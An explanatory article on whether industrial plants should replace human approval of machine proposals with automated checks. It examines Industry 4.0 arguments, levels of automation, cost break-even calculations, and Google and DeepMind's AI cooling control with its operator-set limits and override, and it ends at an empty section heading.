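# Human approval and machine decision-making in automated industrial operations

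## What a human sign-off is and what takes its place

Factories, process plants and utilities use operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Much of this technology now also produces proposals, which are suggested actions that nobody has yet carried out, such as lowering a temperature, replacing a bearing or releasing a batch from the warehouse. A human approval, or sign-off, is a step at which a named person must accept a proposal before it takes effect. A plant can replace this step with an automated evaluation, a software or hardware check that accepts or rejects the proposal without human input.

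Proposals come in several kinds. A set-point change moves the target value that a controller tries to hold, such as a temperature or a flow. A start-up or shutdown brings a unit into or out of production. A maintenance order sends a crew to a machine, a schedule change alters what the plant makes and when, and a product release lets a finished batch go to the customer. Plants vary, but the typical differences look like this:

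| Decision | Time usually available | Can the plant undo it? | What a bad decision can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point change | Minutes | Usually, by restoring the old value | Waste energy, spoil product, push the unit towards an emergency stop |
| Start-up or shutdown | Hours or days; minutes in an emergency | Slowly | Cause a fire or a leak, damage equipment, halt production |
| Maintenance order | Days to weeks | Yes, until work begins | Injure the crew; let a machine fail if the order comes too late |
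| Schedule change | Hours to weeks | Mostly, at a cost | Delay deliveries, leave equipment idle |
| Product release | Hours to days | Hardly, once the goods have left | Harm customers, force a recall |

Faster decisions are not necessarily more harmful. Set-point changes are the most frequent decisions and the easiest to reverse. Product release can wait for hours, and for some products, such as medicines, the law requires a person to make the decision.

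Maintenance orders put people next to machines. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, summarises Harms-Ringdahl's 1985 analysis of Swedish injury records. A quarter of the accidents involving a control system happened while the operator was correcting a deviation, most often freeing stuck material, and another 16 per cent happened during adjustment. Gawron adds that designers rarely consider the procedure for restarting an automated system.

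### The layers of plant control

Engineers arrange plant control in layers, and the Purdue Model is a widely used map of them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses a version with levels 0 to 5. Level 0 contains sensors and the valves, motors and other actuators that act on the process. Level 1 contains local controllers. Level 2 supervises a single unit or line and includes the operator's screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes manufacturing execution systems, which track orders and batches, and historians, which store plant data. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks.

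According to Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, each layer passes its decisions to the layer below as set points. Lower layers make decisions more often. Companies typically set their corporate plans weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to the textbook section *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy*. In the hierarchy described in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), a real-time optimiser further down calculates the plant's most economical operating point. A supervisory controller then steers the process towards that point, usually using a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond. At the bottom, regulatory controllers act within seconds. Most are PID controllers, which calculate a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

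*A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) gives a working rule that lower controllers should respond at least five times faster than those above them. If an optimiser's changes take an hour to take full effect, the controllers below it should respond within about twelve minutes. Otherwise, new targets arrive before the process has settled on the old ones.

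Approvals happen in the middle and upper layers. In the control room, an operator accepts set points and starts or stops equipment. Maintenance planners and quality managers usually sign off in site-wide systems at level 3, and schedule changes come from the business side. For AI that only makes recommendations, CISA suggests using the plant's existing change management process, in which staff review and approve modifications.

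Machines have made low-level control adjustments without human approval for decades. After the Second World War, analogue PID controllers and a simpler two-term version became the main control mechanism in a wide range of industries (Bennett, 1993, *Development of the PID controller*). A controller that corrects a flow every second acts too often for a person to approve each correction.

Protective equipment also acts without human approval. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition is met. For example, it can keep a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls, and brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip, and requiring a person to approve it would defeat its purpose.

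The dispute over sign-off therefore concerns decisions about which targets the controllers should hold and what to do in the wide range of conditions between normal control and an emergency trip. A plant can lose a great deal in that range. With a poorly chosen set point, it may make unsaleable material all night without triggering a trip.

In closed-loop control, the system's output changes the process directly, without a person passing it on. A computer began closed-loop control at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, as early as 15 March 1959, according to Åström's *Travels in Process Reality*.

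### Four steps in a decision

It helps to separate four steps that ordinary speech runs together. Someone or something proposes an action, evaluates whether it is sound, authorises it, and carries it out. A person or a machine can hold each step, and the common arrangements divide them as follows:

| Arrangement | Propose | Evaluate | Authorise | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
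| Advice | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Sign-off | Machine | Person, perhaps with software aids | Person | Machine |
| Automated evaluation | Machine | Separate check | Separate check, under rules that people set | Machine |
| Unchecked closed loop | Machine | No separate step | No separate step | Machine |

A machine can also check a person's command, as when an operator presses "start" and an interlock blocks it.

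The choice between advice and direct action goes back to the first process computers. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control Concepts*, described computers that calculated yields and heat balances for an operator, who reset the instruments accordingly, and others that moved the set points themselves. Some installations could switch from advice to action once the plant had the necessary data and what Freilich called "operating confidence". In *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer recalled being "a bit spooked" in a paper-mill control room where the knobs turned by themselves as a computer changed the set points.

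Evaluating and authorising are easy to confuse because a careful operator does both with one click, but a careless or hurried operator can authorise without evaluating. In the automated arrangement, the two steps happen at different times. Engineers decide in advance which proposals are acceptable and write that decision into the check, which then applies it to each case. People still exercise authority, but over a class of actions instead of each one. TechTarget's *AI operating models*, an article about data centres, uses the term "human-in-command" for a similar arrangement in which people set the objectives and limits and AI operates within them.

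### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Fagan (2022), in *On the Loop*, a column on manufacturing, also distinguishes the two by whether the system needs prior approval. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the system's ordinary operation.

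TechTarget gives an example of each. Engineers approve the shutdown of a rack of servers before it happens (in the loop). Software moves work between machines while operators watch dashboards and can override it (on the loop). Cooling equipment adjusts itself from sensor readings (out of the loop). The on-the-loop job long predates current AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

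Three labels make for a coarse scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, offered a finer one. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, credits them as among the first to publish the idea that automation is a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a widely cited version in 2000, which Gawron reproduces. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

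1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own logic calls for that.
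10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

A sign-off in which software carries out the approved action is level 5. A person can stop the action at both level 5 and level 6, but if the operator does nothing, level 5 leaves the plant as it is, while level 6 lets the change go ahead.

The 2000 paper also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A plant may fully automate its data collection, analysis and valve movements but still require a person's signature when an action is selected, so a high overall degree of automation does not show whether a person approves anything.

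Both schemes have limits. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by Kaber, agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The ten levels are also a poor fit for sign-off because they treat "the computer" as a single party. An optimiser that acts unchecked and one whose every proposal must pass an independent check can both be rated level 7. The four steps above distinguish the two, and the case for automated evaluation depends on that difference.

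### One proposal on a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Heat at the base drives vapour upward, and the lighter component leaves at the top while the heavier one leaves at the bottom. Columns were early candidates for computer control. Freilich reported that Sun Oil planned to try several computers on a full-size refinery column that separated isobutane from normal butane at about 200 barrels an hour.

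This example uses invented figures for a similar column operating today. An upstream unit fixes the feed flow, and one purity set point governs the separation, much as in the column that *Simultaneous mixed-integer dynamic scheduling of processes and their energy systems* (2021) models. Purer isobutane needs more heat. Every five minutes, an optimiser reads the plant's measurements and the energy price and proposes a new purity set point. Each change is small because the column takes longer than five minutes to settle. Lower-level controllers adjust the steam to the base and the liquid returned to the top.

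The product must be at least 95.5 per cent isobutane. The operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the plant may run, allows purity set points from 95.5 to 98.5 per cent. A safety instrumented system shuts off the steam if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whether a person or a machine chose the set point.

At 14:05 the price of fuel rises, and the optimiser proposes to lower the purity set point from 97.0 to 96.6 per cent.

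Suppose first that an operator must approve. The proposal appears on her screen with the expected saving. She is dealing with an alarm on another unit and does not get to the proposal until 14:07. She looks at the recent temperatures, sees nothing odd and accepts, and the software passes the new value to the controllers. The decision latency, the time between the end of the analysis and the approval of a response, is two minutes. If she had rejected the proposal, or not answered before the next one replaced it at 14:10, the column would have stayed at 97.0. Over a twelve-hour shift she will receive 144 of these proposals. At a minute each, they would take nearly two and a half hours.

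An automated check handles the same proposal in less than a second. It confirms that 96.6 lies inside the envelope, that the step is no larger than the half point the plant's engineers allow, and that the purity analyser is sending a signal. The controllers then receive the new value, and the software logs the change. If any test had failed, the old set point would have stayed in force and the operator would have seen an alarm. She remains on the loop, free to intervene, but the change no longer waits for her approval.

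Suppose the analyser has been reading half a point too high since the morning, and a technician mentioned it at the change of shift. When the screen shows 97.0 per cent isobutane, the column is producing 96.5. The 14:05 proposal does no harm, but two more cuts of the same size would bring the reading down to 95.8 and the true purity to 95.3, which is below the specification. An operator who remembers the technician's remark will refuse the later cuts, but one who has forgotten it or is busy with the other alarm may accept them. The automated check will pass them unless an engineer has given it a second measurement to compare with the first. The safety instrumented system will not act, because impure butane does not raise the pressure.

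## How Industry 4.0 writing argues for removing human approval

A two-minute wait for approval makes very little difference to the distillation column. The best-known argument for removing approval comes from writing on Industry 4.0 and starts with slower decisions, which take a company days or weeks. A group within Germany's Industry-Science Research Alliance introduced the term (in German, Industrie 4.0) in 2011. It means the widespread use of connected information technology in manufacturing, and the number refers to a fourth industrial revolution.

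*Industrie 4.0 Maturity Index* (Schuh, Anderl et al., 2020) makes a detailed case for removing human approval. The index is a guide that manufacturers can use to assess their progress and plan their next steps. acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, published it in 2017 and updated it in 2020. Schuh and colleagues see the chief economic potential of Industry 4.0 in faster decisions and faster adaptation. They complain that companies can take weeks or even months to decide, and that managers often rely on intuition when they could use data.

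### The latency curve

The argument rests on a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the time since an event, such as a breakdown on a production line or a change in what customers want. The vertical axis shows how much the company gains by responding. The gain falls as time passes, and four delays, or latencies, separate the event from the response. Schuh and colleagues pair each delay with technologies that shorten it:

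| Delay | Starts with | Ends when | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight latency | The event | The company has information about it | Real-time data, connected systems |
| Analysis latency | That information | The analysis is complete | Large-scale data analysis, machine learning |
| Decision latency | The completed analysis | Someone approves a measure | Decision support, automated decision making |
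| Action latency | The approval | The measure takes effect | Connected processes, cyber-physical systems |

Cyber-physical systems are machines with built-in sensors, actuators, processors and a network connection, so that software can act on them directly.

In a hypothetical example, a bearing begins to fail at 08:00. The vibration readings reach the maintenance system at 09:00, and software identifies the fault at 09:30. A planner approves the repair at 13:30, and the crew finishes at 17:30. The response takes nine and a half hours, four of which are decision latency.

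The diagram lists two remedies for decision latency without ranking them. Decision support, such as a clear display of the problem and the options, helps a person decide sooner, while automated decision making takes the decision away from the person. Elsewhere, Schuh and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which speed up approvals, make them easier to follow and let the company revoke them. A company that accepts the curve can therefore shorten its decision latency and still keep its sign-offs.

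### The stage without human assistance

The case for removing the person comes from the index's six stages of development. At the first two, computerisation and connectivity, a company introduces computers and links them. At the third, visibility, sensors feed a continuously updated data model of the company, which Schuh and colleagues call its digital shadow. At the fourth, transparency, engineers use this model to work out why things happen. At the fifth, predictive capacity, the company simulates what is likely to happen next, but people still carry out any measures needed.

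At the sixth stage, adaptability, the company hands certain decisions to its IT systems. It has reached the goal when it can use its data to make the best decisions in the shortest time and carry out the resulting measures "without human assistance". For example, software may change the order of production because it predicts that a machine will fail.

Schuh and colleagues write that how far a company should automate decisions depends on how complex the decisions are and on the balance of cost and benefit. They say it is often best to automate only individual processes, and they suggest starting with operations that repeat. They also call for carefully assessing the risks of automating "approvals and acknowledgements for customers and suppliers".

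This last warning concerns acknowledgements to customers, such as a confirmed delivery date, which commit the company to an outsider. Schuh and colleagues do not extend it to the operator who accepts a set point or the planner who signs a maintenance order. The same reasoning could cover them, since sending a crew to the wrong machine is also hard to undo.

In the 2017 edition of the index, Schuh and colleagues wrote that companies often wrongly reduce Industry 4.0 to digitalisation or full automation. Much of the index deals with organisation and culture, including employees' willingness to change and to discuss mistakes openly.

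### Who decides in a decentralised decision

Other Industry 4.0 writing concerns where decisions are made. Hermann, Pentek and Otto (2016) noted that there was no generally accepted understanding of Industry 4.0, and used a text analysis and a literature review to derive design principles, including decentralised decisions. Under this principle, as usually worded, machines and people at the edge of the system act as independently as possible and pass only exceptions and conflicting goals to a higher level.

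Some later summaries of the decentralisation principle leave out both the people and the exceptions. MEDIU's *Principle of 4.0 Industrial Revolution*, a web page from a Malaysian university, defines decentralisation as the ability of cyber-physical systems "to make decisions on their own". Read this way, the principle calls for removing human approval, whereas the fuller wording passes unusual cases to a higher level, where a person may well decide them.

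When Schuh and colleagues discuss who should hold decision rights, the decentralised decision-makers are mostly employees. People near a machine know the facts better than headquarters does, and sending those facts up the hierarchy costs money. But local decisions may conflict with one another or with the company's wider aims. Schuh and colleagues argue that better data reduces this conflict, so more employees can decide for themselves. An operator who no longer has to ask the plant manager decides faster, and a person still approves the action.

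Machines make the decisions in SMART FACE, a publicly funded German project on small-batch production of electric vehicles. *Using the Industrie 4.0 Maturity Index in Industry*, a companion volume from 2020, describes the project's model factory. Assembly stations and automated vehicles negotiate jobs among themselves under rules that set targets, such as the shortest route or the fastest processing time. If one station fails, the others can carry on. The model factory illustrates the principle but provides little evidence of how often such decisions go wrong in ordinary production.

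The 2013 recommendations by Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig for putting Industry 4.0 into practice in Germany describe machines that trigger actions and control one another independently, but also promise workers more responsibility. Kagermann wrote the forewords to both editions of the later index, and Wahlster co-edited the first, so the agreement between these texts is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

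### Autonomy levels and supplier roadmaps

Plattform Industrie 4.0, the network through which German government and industry coordinate the initiative, has published a scale of autonomy for industrial plants. It runs from full human control at level 0 to operation without people present at level 5. In the middle of the scale, a person still confirms solutions that the system suggests. The scale is a classification, so being at level 3 rather than level 5 is not a failure. Kagermann also connects the Plattform with the index, since acatech's *New edition of Industrie 4.0 Maturity Index provides guidance for businesses* lists him as chairman of acatech's trustees and as the Plattform's global representative.

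Suppliers of control systems have drawn up their own routes. Wiese, in *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, an article from the Swiss-Swedish supplier ABB, borrows the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles:

- Level 0: people control everything, as when operators start up and tune a plant.
- Level 1: control loops hold individual variables at their set points.
- Level 2: operators watch from the control room and step in when an alarm sounds.
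- Level 3: the plant runs continuously with a handful of service staff on site.
- Level 4: the system does everything in certain circumstances, and people need not pay attention.
- Level 5: the system does everything in all circumstances.

Wiese put current plants between levels 2 and 3 and thought most industries were far from level 4. The comparison with cars leaves out human approval, because a driver does not approve each turn of the wheel before the car makes it. A plant can be at level 2 on this scale whether its operators approve new set points or only watch them change.

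Wiese is more direct about approval when he discusses engineering, the work of configuring a plant. Software could collect the settings that engineers around the world have chosen for similar equipment and suggest them to an engineer, who would still make the choice. Later, the plant could change its own configuration, for instance between summer and winter. He expects AI to replace today's distributed control systems entirely, though slowly, because so much equipment is already in use.

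*From Automation to Autonomy*, an article by the Japanese supplier Yokogawa, is more cautious. Yokogawa describes a step-by-step move from industrial automation to autonomy, and expects companies that want complete autonomy to pay for it when they judge it the best investment. The company concedes that some processes are difficult or impossible to automate efficiently, and suggests automating selected procedures within them.

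Yokogawa also gives reasons that have little to do with speed. In a 2019 survey of the oil and gas industry, 43 per cent of staff were 45 or older, and 40 per cent of respondents said they already felt the effects of a skills shortage. Robots could also do the work that puts people in danger. These are good reasons to reduce the number of workers needed and keep people out of hazardous areas, but a person can still approve a proposal from a safe distance.

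| Source | Place of full autonomy | Stated limits | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuh and colleagues | Highest of six stages; each company chooses its target | Often best to automate only individual processes | Sponsors sell industrial equipment, software and services |
| Plattform Industrie 4.0 | Highest level of a classification | People confirm solutions at the middle level | Industry takes part in the network |
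| Wiese | The destination | Most plants far from level 4; slow replacement of old systems | ABB sells control systems |
| Yokogawa | An option for companies that see a return | Some processes resist efficient automation | Yokogawa sells control systems |

ABB has the plainest commercial interest, since Wiese ends the article by recommending ABB Ability, the company's own digital platform. The sponsors of the index's first edition included PTC, which sells industrial software, and Beckhoff, which makes controllers. The Industrie 4.0 Maturity Center, which carries out assessments based on the index, also helped the chemical manufacturer Kuraray choose a data platform. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and most of the sponsors would profit long before the sixth stage, since companies need sensors, networks and software to reach the third.

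### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out a formal argument for removing every sign-off. A reader who wants that conclusion needs four premises:

1. A response loses value as time passes.
2. Human approval causes much of the delay.
3. A machine would decide at least as well as the person it replaces.
4. The highest stage of a maturity scale is the right goal for every company.

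If only the first three hold for a decision in a particular plant, they support automating that decision there. A general recommendation to automate also requires the last.

### Whether value falls with time

The curve has no numbers on either axis. Schuh and colleagues adapted it from a 2002 article by Hackathorn and a 2010 chapter on business process analytics by zur Muehlen and Shapiro. It illustrates a plausible relationship, and a plant has to find out how steep its own curve is.

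The curve is clearly right for a line that is producing scrap, since every minute adds to the loss. Other decisions lose value much more slowly. A finished batch in the warehouse is usually worth about as much at four o'clock as at noon. A repair that the machine will not need for a month may be cheapest at the next planned stop, so ordering it immediately gains nothing. Sometimes a delay even helps, because a laboratory result due in twenty minutes may show that a sensor is faulty and the product is fine.

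The benefit of cutting an hour of delay also depends on how long the response takes. If the value drops sharply at first and then levels off, cutting an hour helps a great deal when the response takes two hours but hardly at all when it takes two weeks.

The curve also leaves out wrong responses, which is a more serious omission. It shows how a good response loses value when it comes late, but a bad response that takes effect at once would score as well as a good one. Anyone who uses the curve to argue for removing a check has to account for the harm from errors separately.

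### Whether approval is the slow step

Much of the evidence in the index points to delays other than waiting for approval. Schuh and colleagues blame late responses partly on information systems that do not pass data smoothly from capture to analysis, and they report that employees spend a lot of time searching for information and waiting for it. Removing the approver would not reduce these insight and analysis latencies.

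One metalworking company fitted sound sensors to an old machine and found that the readings indicated how much longer a tool would last. The company had not connected the system to its network, so employees still had to create maintenance jobs by hand. A data connection would have let the system create the jobs automatically, and a planner could still have approved them.

In the companion volume, Schuh and colleagues report that short machine stoppages made up a significant share of downtime at a German chocolate factory, but that the factory did not record them systematically. As a result, nobody could analyse the causes or get as far as approving a remedy.

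Approval can be slow, and it is reasonable to criticise decisions that take weeks or months. Even in those cases, "decision latency" includes both the time a proposal waits because the approver is asleep, in a meeting or unaware of it, and the time the approver spends thinking. A better alert, a digital signature or a deputy with authority to sign can shorten the wait without reducing the time for thinking. Only the delay that remains after such fixes is an argument for removing the approver.

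### Whether a machine decides as well

By definition, a company reaches the sixth stage when its systems make decisions with the best possible results, which leaves open how the company would know that they do. Schuh and colleagues argue that decisions based on data are faster and better than decisions based on one person's experience, and they cite Google as an example. But in that example, Google's employees use data to make the decisions themselves, so it is an argument for decision support.

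Schuh and colleagues also explain why a machine may do worse than a person. Poor data leads to wrong results, and sensors may miss what an operator notices first-hand, such as a change in the noise a machine makes. Only conversation passes that knowledge on, as when the technician mentioned the faulty analyser at the change of shift. Schuh and colleagues want employees to understand how a system reaches its decisions and to keep a critical eye on it. A company that removes an approval step needs to give them another occasion to do so.

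The suppliers argue instead that people decide badly. Wiese calls human error the main cause of production failures and plant shutdowns. Judging by its headline, the news item he cites makes a different claim, that manufacturing is the sector most prone to unplanned downtime from human error. Manufacturing could rank first even if most of its downtime had other causes. Yokogawa cites a 2017 survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, which attributed 23 per cent of unplanned downtime incidents in manufacturing to human error. That figure does not separate approving a bad proposal from other errors, such as fitting a part wrongly, so it cannot show how many incidents automated approval would prevent.

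Wiese acknowledges that machine learning can be wrong. A control loop always responds in the same way to the same input, while machine learning gives an answer that is probably right. He suggests that a response that is 80 per cent reliable today might soon be 99 per cent reliable, which he regards as close to conventional control across a whole plant. He gives no measurements for either figure. Whether 99 per cent is good enough depends on the consequences of the remaining errors.

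### Whether everyone should aim for the top

Schuh and colleagues write that each company should choose the stage that offers it the best balance of costs and benefits, but their presentation suggests that higher stages are better. The word "maturity" makes a lower stage sound like a shortcoming, the stages follow a rising line marked "value", and Kagermann promises in his foreword to the 2020 edition that the factory of the future will be "hyperconnected, smart and autonomous". The companion volume calls companies at the first stage "laggards" and those at the third "leaders".

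The companies that used the index had more modest plans. Harting, a maker of industrial connectors whose main site served as a test case, drew up more than 30 measures to reach the fourth stage and left the fifth and sixth for a later assessment. The chocolate factory also aimed for the fourth stage.

In the companion volume, Schuh and colleagues report on 70 companies that the Maturity Center had assessed by 2020. Sixteen per cent were at the first stage, 80 per cent at the second and 4 per cent at the third. None had reached the fourth. These scores are averages across a whole company, so a single process may have been further along. The companies had also chosen to use the index, so they may have been keener on Industry 4.0 than most.

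No company in the sample acted without human assistance throughout its operations, so the sample cannot show what a company gains by doing so. That evidence has to come from individual plants that have handed decisions to machines. Schuh and colleagues expected manufacturers to turn increasingly to the top two stages over the following five years. The European Commission has meanwhile promoted Industry 5.0, which makes human-centred work a goal in its own right, so whether companies should aim for the higher stages is also open to dispute.

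### An hour's delay against a wrong stop

An example with invented figures shows how the premises interact. Software monitors a moulding line and proposes a stop when it detects a fault in the material. Until the shift manager approves the stop, the line produces scrap that costs €600 an hour. Approval takes an hour, so letting the software stop the line itself saves €600 per event.

Sometimes the software is wrong and the line is working properly. If the line stops anyway, material hardens in the moulds, and the cleaning and lost production cost €40,000. We assume for now that the manager would have caught every such mistake.

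The expected cost of wrong stops cancels out the €600 saving per event at an error rate of about 1.5 per cent (600 ÷ 40,000). Over 100 automatic stops, the plant saves about €60,000 in scrap. If one of those stops is wrong, the plant is still about €20,000 ahead, but if two are wrong, it is about €20,000 behind.

The general rule needs five quantities. Let c be the cost of an hour's delay, L the length of the approval in hours, K the cost of a wrong action, p the share of proposals that are wrong, and d the share of wrong proposals that the approver would have stopped. Removing approval pays on average if

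p < (c × L) ÷ (d × K).

Changing one figure at a time moves the limit a long way:

| Change to the example | Saving per event | Highest error rate at which automation pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | €600 | 1.5% |
| Scrap costs €6,000 an hour | €6,000 | 15% |
| Approval takes ten minutes | €100 | 0.25% |
| A wrong stop costs €2,000 | €600 | 30% |
| The manager would miss half of the wrong stops | €600 | 3% |

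The ten-minute case matters most for the claim that approval is the slow step. If the proposal sits in the manager's inbox for 50 minutes of the hour and he needs only ten to consider it, an alert on his phone saves €500 of the €600 and adds no risk of a wrong stop. Full automation would save another €100, which would justify it only if the software were wrong no more than once in 400 times.

The last row favours automation. An approver who misses half of the mistakes is half as useful as one who catches them all, and one who accepts everything adds an hour's delay without catching any. If the approver also rejects some good proposals, the case for keeping human approval weakens further. However, the calculation leaves out injuries, which a plant should not weigh against savings on scrap.

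With the original figures, Wiese's two percentages fall on opposite sides of the limit. If they described the share of correct stops, software would gain about €200 per event at 99 per cent and lose about €7,400 at 80 per cent.

An automated check can make weaker software profitable. Suppose 5 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong. Without any check, the plant loses about €1,400 per event. If a separate check that takes seconds catches 80 per cent of the wrong proposals, one bad stop gets through in every hundred proposals, and the plant gains about €200 per event, as long as the check rejects few good proposals. If it catches only 70 per cent, the plant breaks even.

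## Plants that moved from human approval to direct machine control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built an AI system that recommended ways to save energy when cooling Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. In August 2018 Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly at several data centres, under the operators' supervision.

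### Too much work to approve

The change began when the operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

Google's operators objected to the work of approving proposals, while Industry 4.0 writers object to the delay approval causes. The direct system takes new readings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. In a hypothetical example, each proposal saves €6 an hour compared with the old settings, so it can save at most €0.50 before the next one replaces it. A two-minute wait for approval loses €0.20 of that. If the operator spends one of those minutes examining the proposal, and her time costs €60 an hour, the examination costs €1, twice what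 the proposal could have saved.

The break-even rule for the moulding line counted only the cost of delay, c × L. With w for the cost of the approver's time, removing approval pays on average if

p < (c × L + w) ÷ (d × K),

where p is again the share of proposals that are wrong, d the share of those that the approver would have stopped, and K the cost of a wrong action. In the cooling example, the approver's time makes up five-sixths of what the plant saves by removing approval. The plant could also keep the operator and send her one proposal an hour, worth up to €6. It would then follow changes in the weather and the servers' workload less closely.

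### Google's safeguards and savings

Each round starts with a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks, models that learn patterns from data, predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. Among the combinations that stay within its safety limits, the system picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It then sends the instructions from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checks them before carrying them out.

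Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. Uncertainty estimation: the AI calculates a confidence level for every possible action and drops those with a low one.
2. Two-layer verification: the AI system tests its chosen actions against limits that the operators have defined, and the local control system tests them again against its own.
3. Constant communication between the AI in the cloud and the equipment on site.
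4. Continuous monitoring for any breach of the safety limits.
5. Automatic failover, which puts the cooling into a neutral state if the AI does breach a limit.
6. Smooth transfer, which prevents sudden changes during a failover.
7. Backup rules, the conventional control logic on site, which take over when AI control ends.
8. Human override, which is always available and takes precedence over the AI. Operators can leave AI control at any time.

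The second mechanism is an automated evaluation in the sense used here, but it replaces only part of what the operators did. Both layers test whether an action is safe, but nothing checks the neural networks' prediction that it will save energy before the action is taken. An operator vetting a recommendation could consider both safety and energy savings. This gap matters little for cooling, because the system can correct a safe but wasteful setting after about five minutes. The same two checks would protect a plant less well if a poor setting could spoil a batch without breaking a safety limit.

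Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

Reported efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Efficiency is measured by the electrical power needed per ton of cooling, where a ton means removing heat at about 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that used 0.60 kilowatts per ton would use 0.42 after a 30 per cent improvement. The saving applies to the cooling equipment, not to the servers.

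Google made these measurements itself and compared them with its own performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao give no separate figure for the period when operators carried out the recommendations, so the 30 per cent figure does not isolate the gain from removing that step. They attribute the rise from 12 to 30 per cent to learning, as the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Nobody approved individual actions at the start or end of those nine months, so removing approval does not directly explain the rise. Part of the rise may also come from Google's graph, which plots a trailing twelve-month figure. If that figure includes every month, it would have risen as the months before direct control dropped out.

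### The same approach against an automatic controller

Google and DeepMind later tried a similar method at two commercial sites and ran a controlled comparison, working with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. One site was a university plant that supplied chilled water to several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

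In reinforcement learning, a program uses the results of actions to learn which ones earn the best score. Here the score depended only on energy use, and separate limits protected the equipment and the occupants' comfort. Every five minutes, the software read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including set points and whether to run particular machines.

To make the choice, it sampled 100,000 permitted combinations and predicted the effects of each with a group of neural networks. The more the networks disagreed, the less certain the prediction. For a quantity with an upper limit u, such as a water temperature, the software discarded a combination if

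μ + α × σ > u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the predictions, and α sets the degree of caution. Suppose the limit is 7.0 °C, the average prediction is 6.8 °C, the spread is 0.15 °C and α is 2. The sum is 7.1 °C, so the software discards the combination even though the prediction itself is within the limit.

From the remaining combinations, the software usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar allowance for uncertainty. Occasionally it chose one with a less certain prediction to gather information. An operator approving proposals one at a time would have little reason to accept these experiments, because their benefit comes from better decisions later.

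The software and Trane's automatic controller ran each plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to the more frequent conditions. For example, savings of 12 per cent over 300 hours in one set of conditions and 4 per cent over 100 hours in another would average 10 per cent.

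Over three months at each site, the software cut energy use by 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the mixed-use complex, compared with Trane's controller. That controller, which follows fixed rules, also acts without waiting for approval, so the whole saving came from better control. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the buildings for AI, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant.

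The software did best in cool weather with low demand, and the trials took place as the weather was changing between warm and cool, so the saving might be smaller over a whole year that included a hot summer. The developers also evaluated their own system, although the alternating days make their figures more convincing than a comparison with past performance would be.

The trials also suggest that direct control can increase savings indirectly, by improving the data the networks learn from. Trane's fixed rules had repeated many of the same actions, so the networks could learn little about the alternatives from the historical records. The data collected while the software was in control were more varied. Operators who carried out only the recommendations that looked familiar would probably have left a similar gap in the data.

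Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on the latest data, which helped limit drift, the loss of a model's accuracy as plant conditions come to differ from the data used to build it. Chillers slowly lose efficiency as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when they are cleaned. Temperature sensors also lose their calibration. The software learned to correct for some sensor errors, which the simple check on the isobutane column could not do.

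*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence does not rule out a predictive controller. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The type of controller makes little difference here, since either type can act without human approval.

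### Valves that operators used to set by hand

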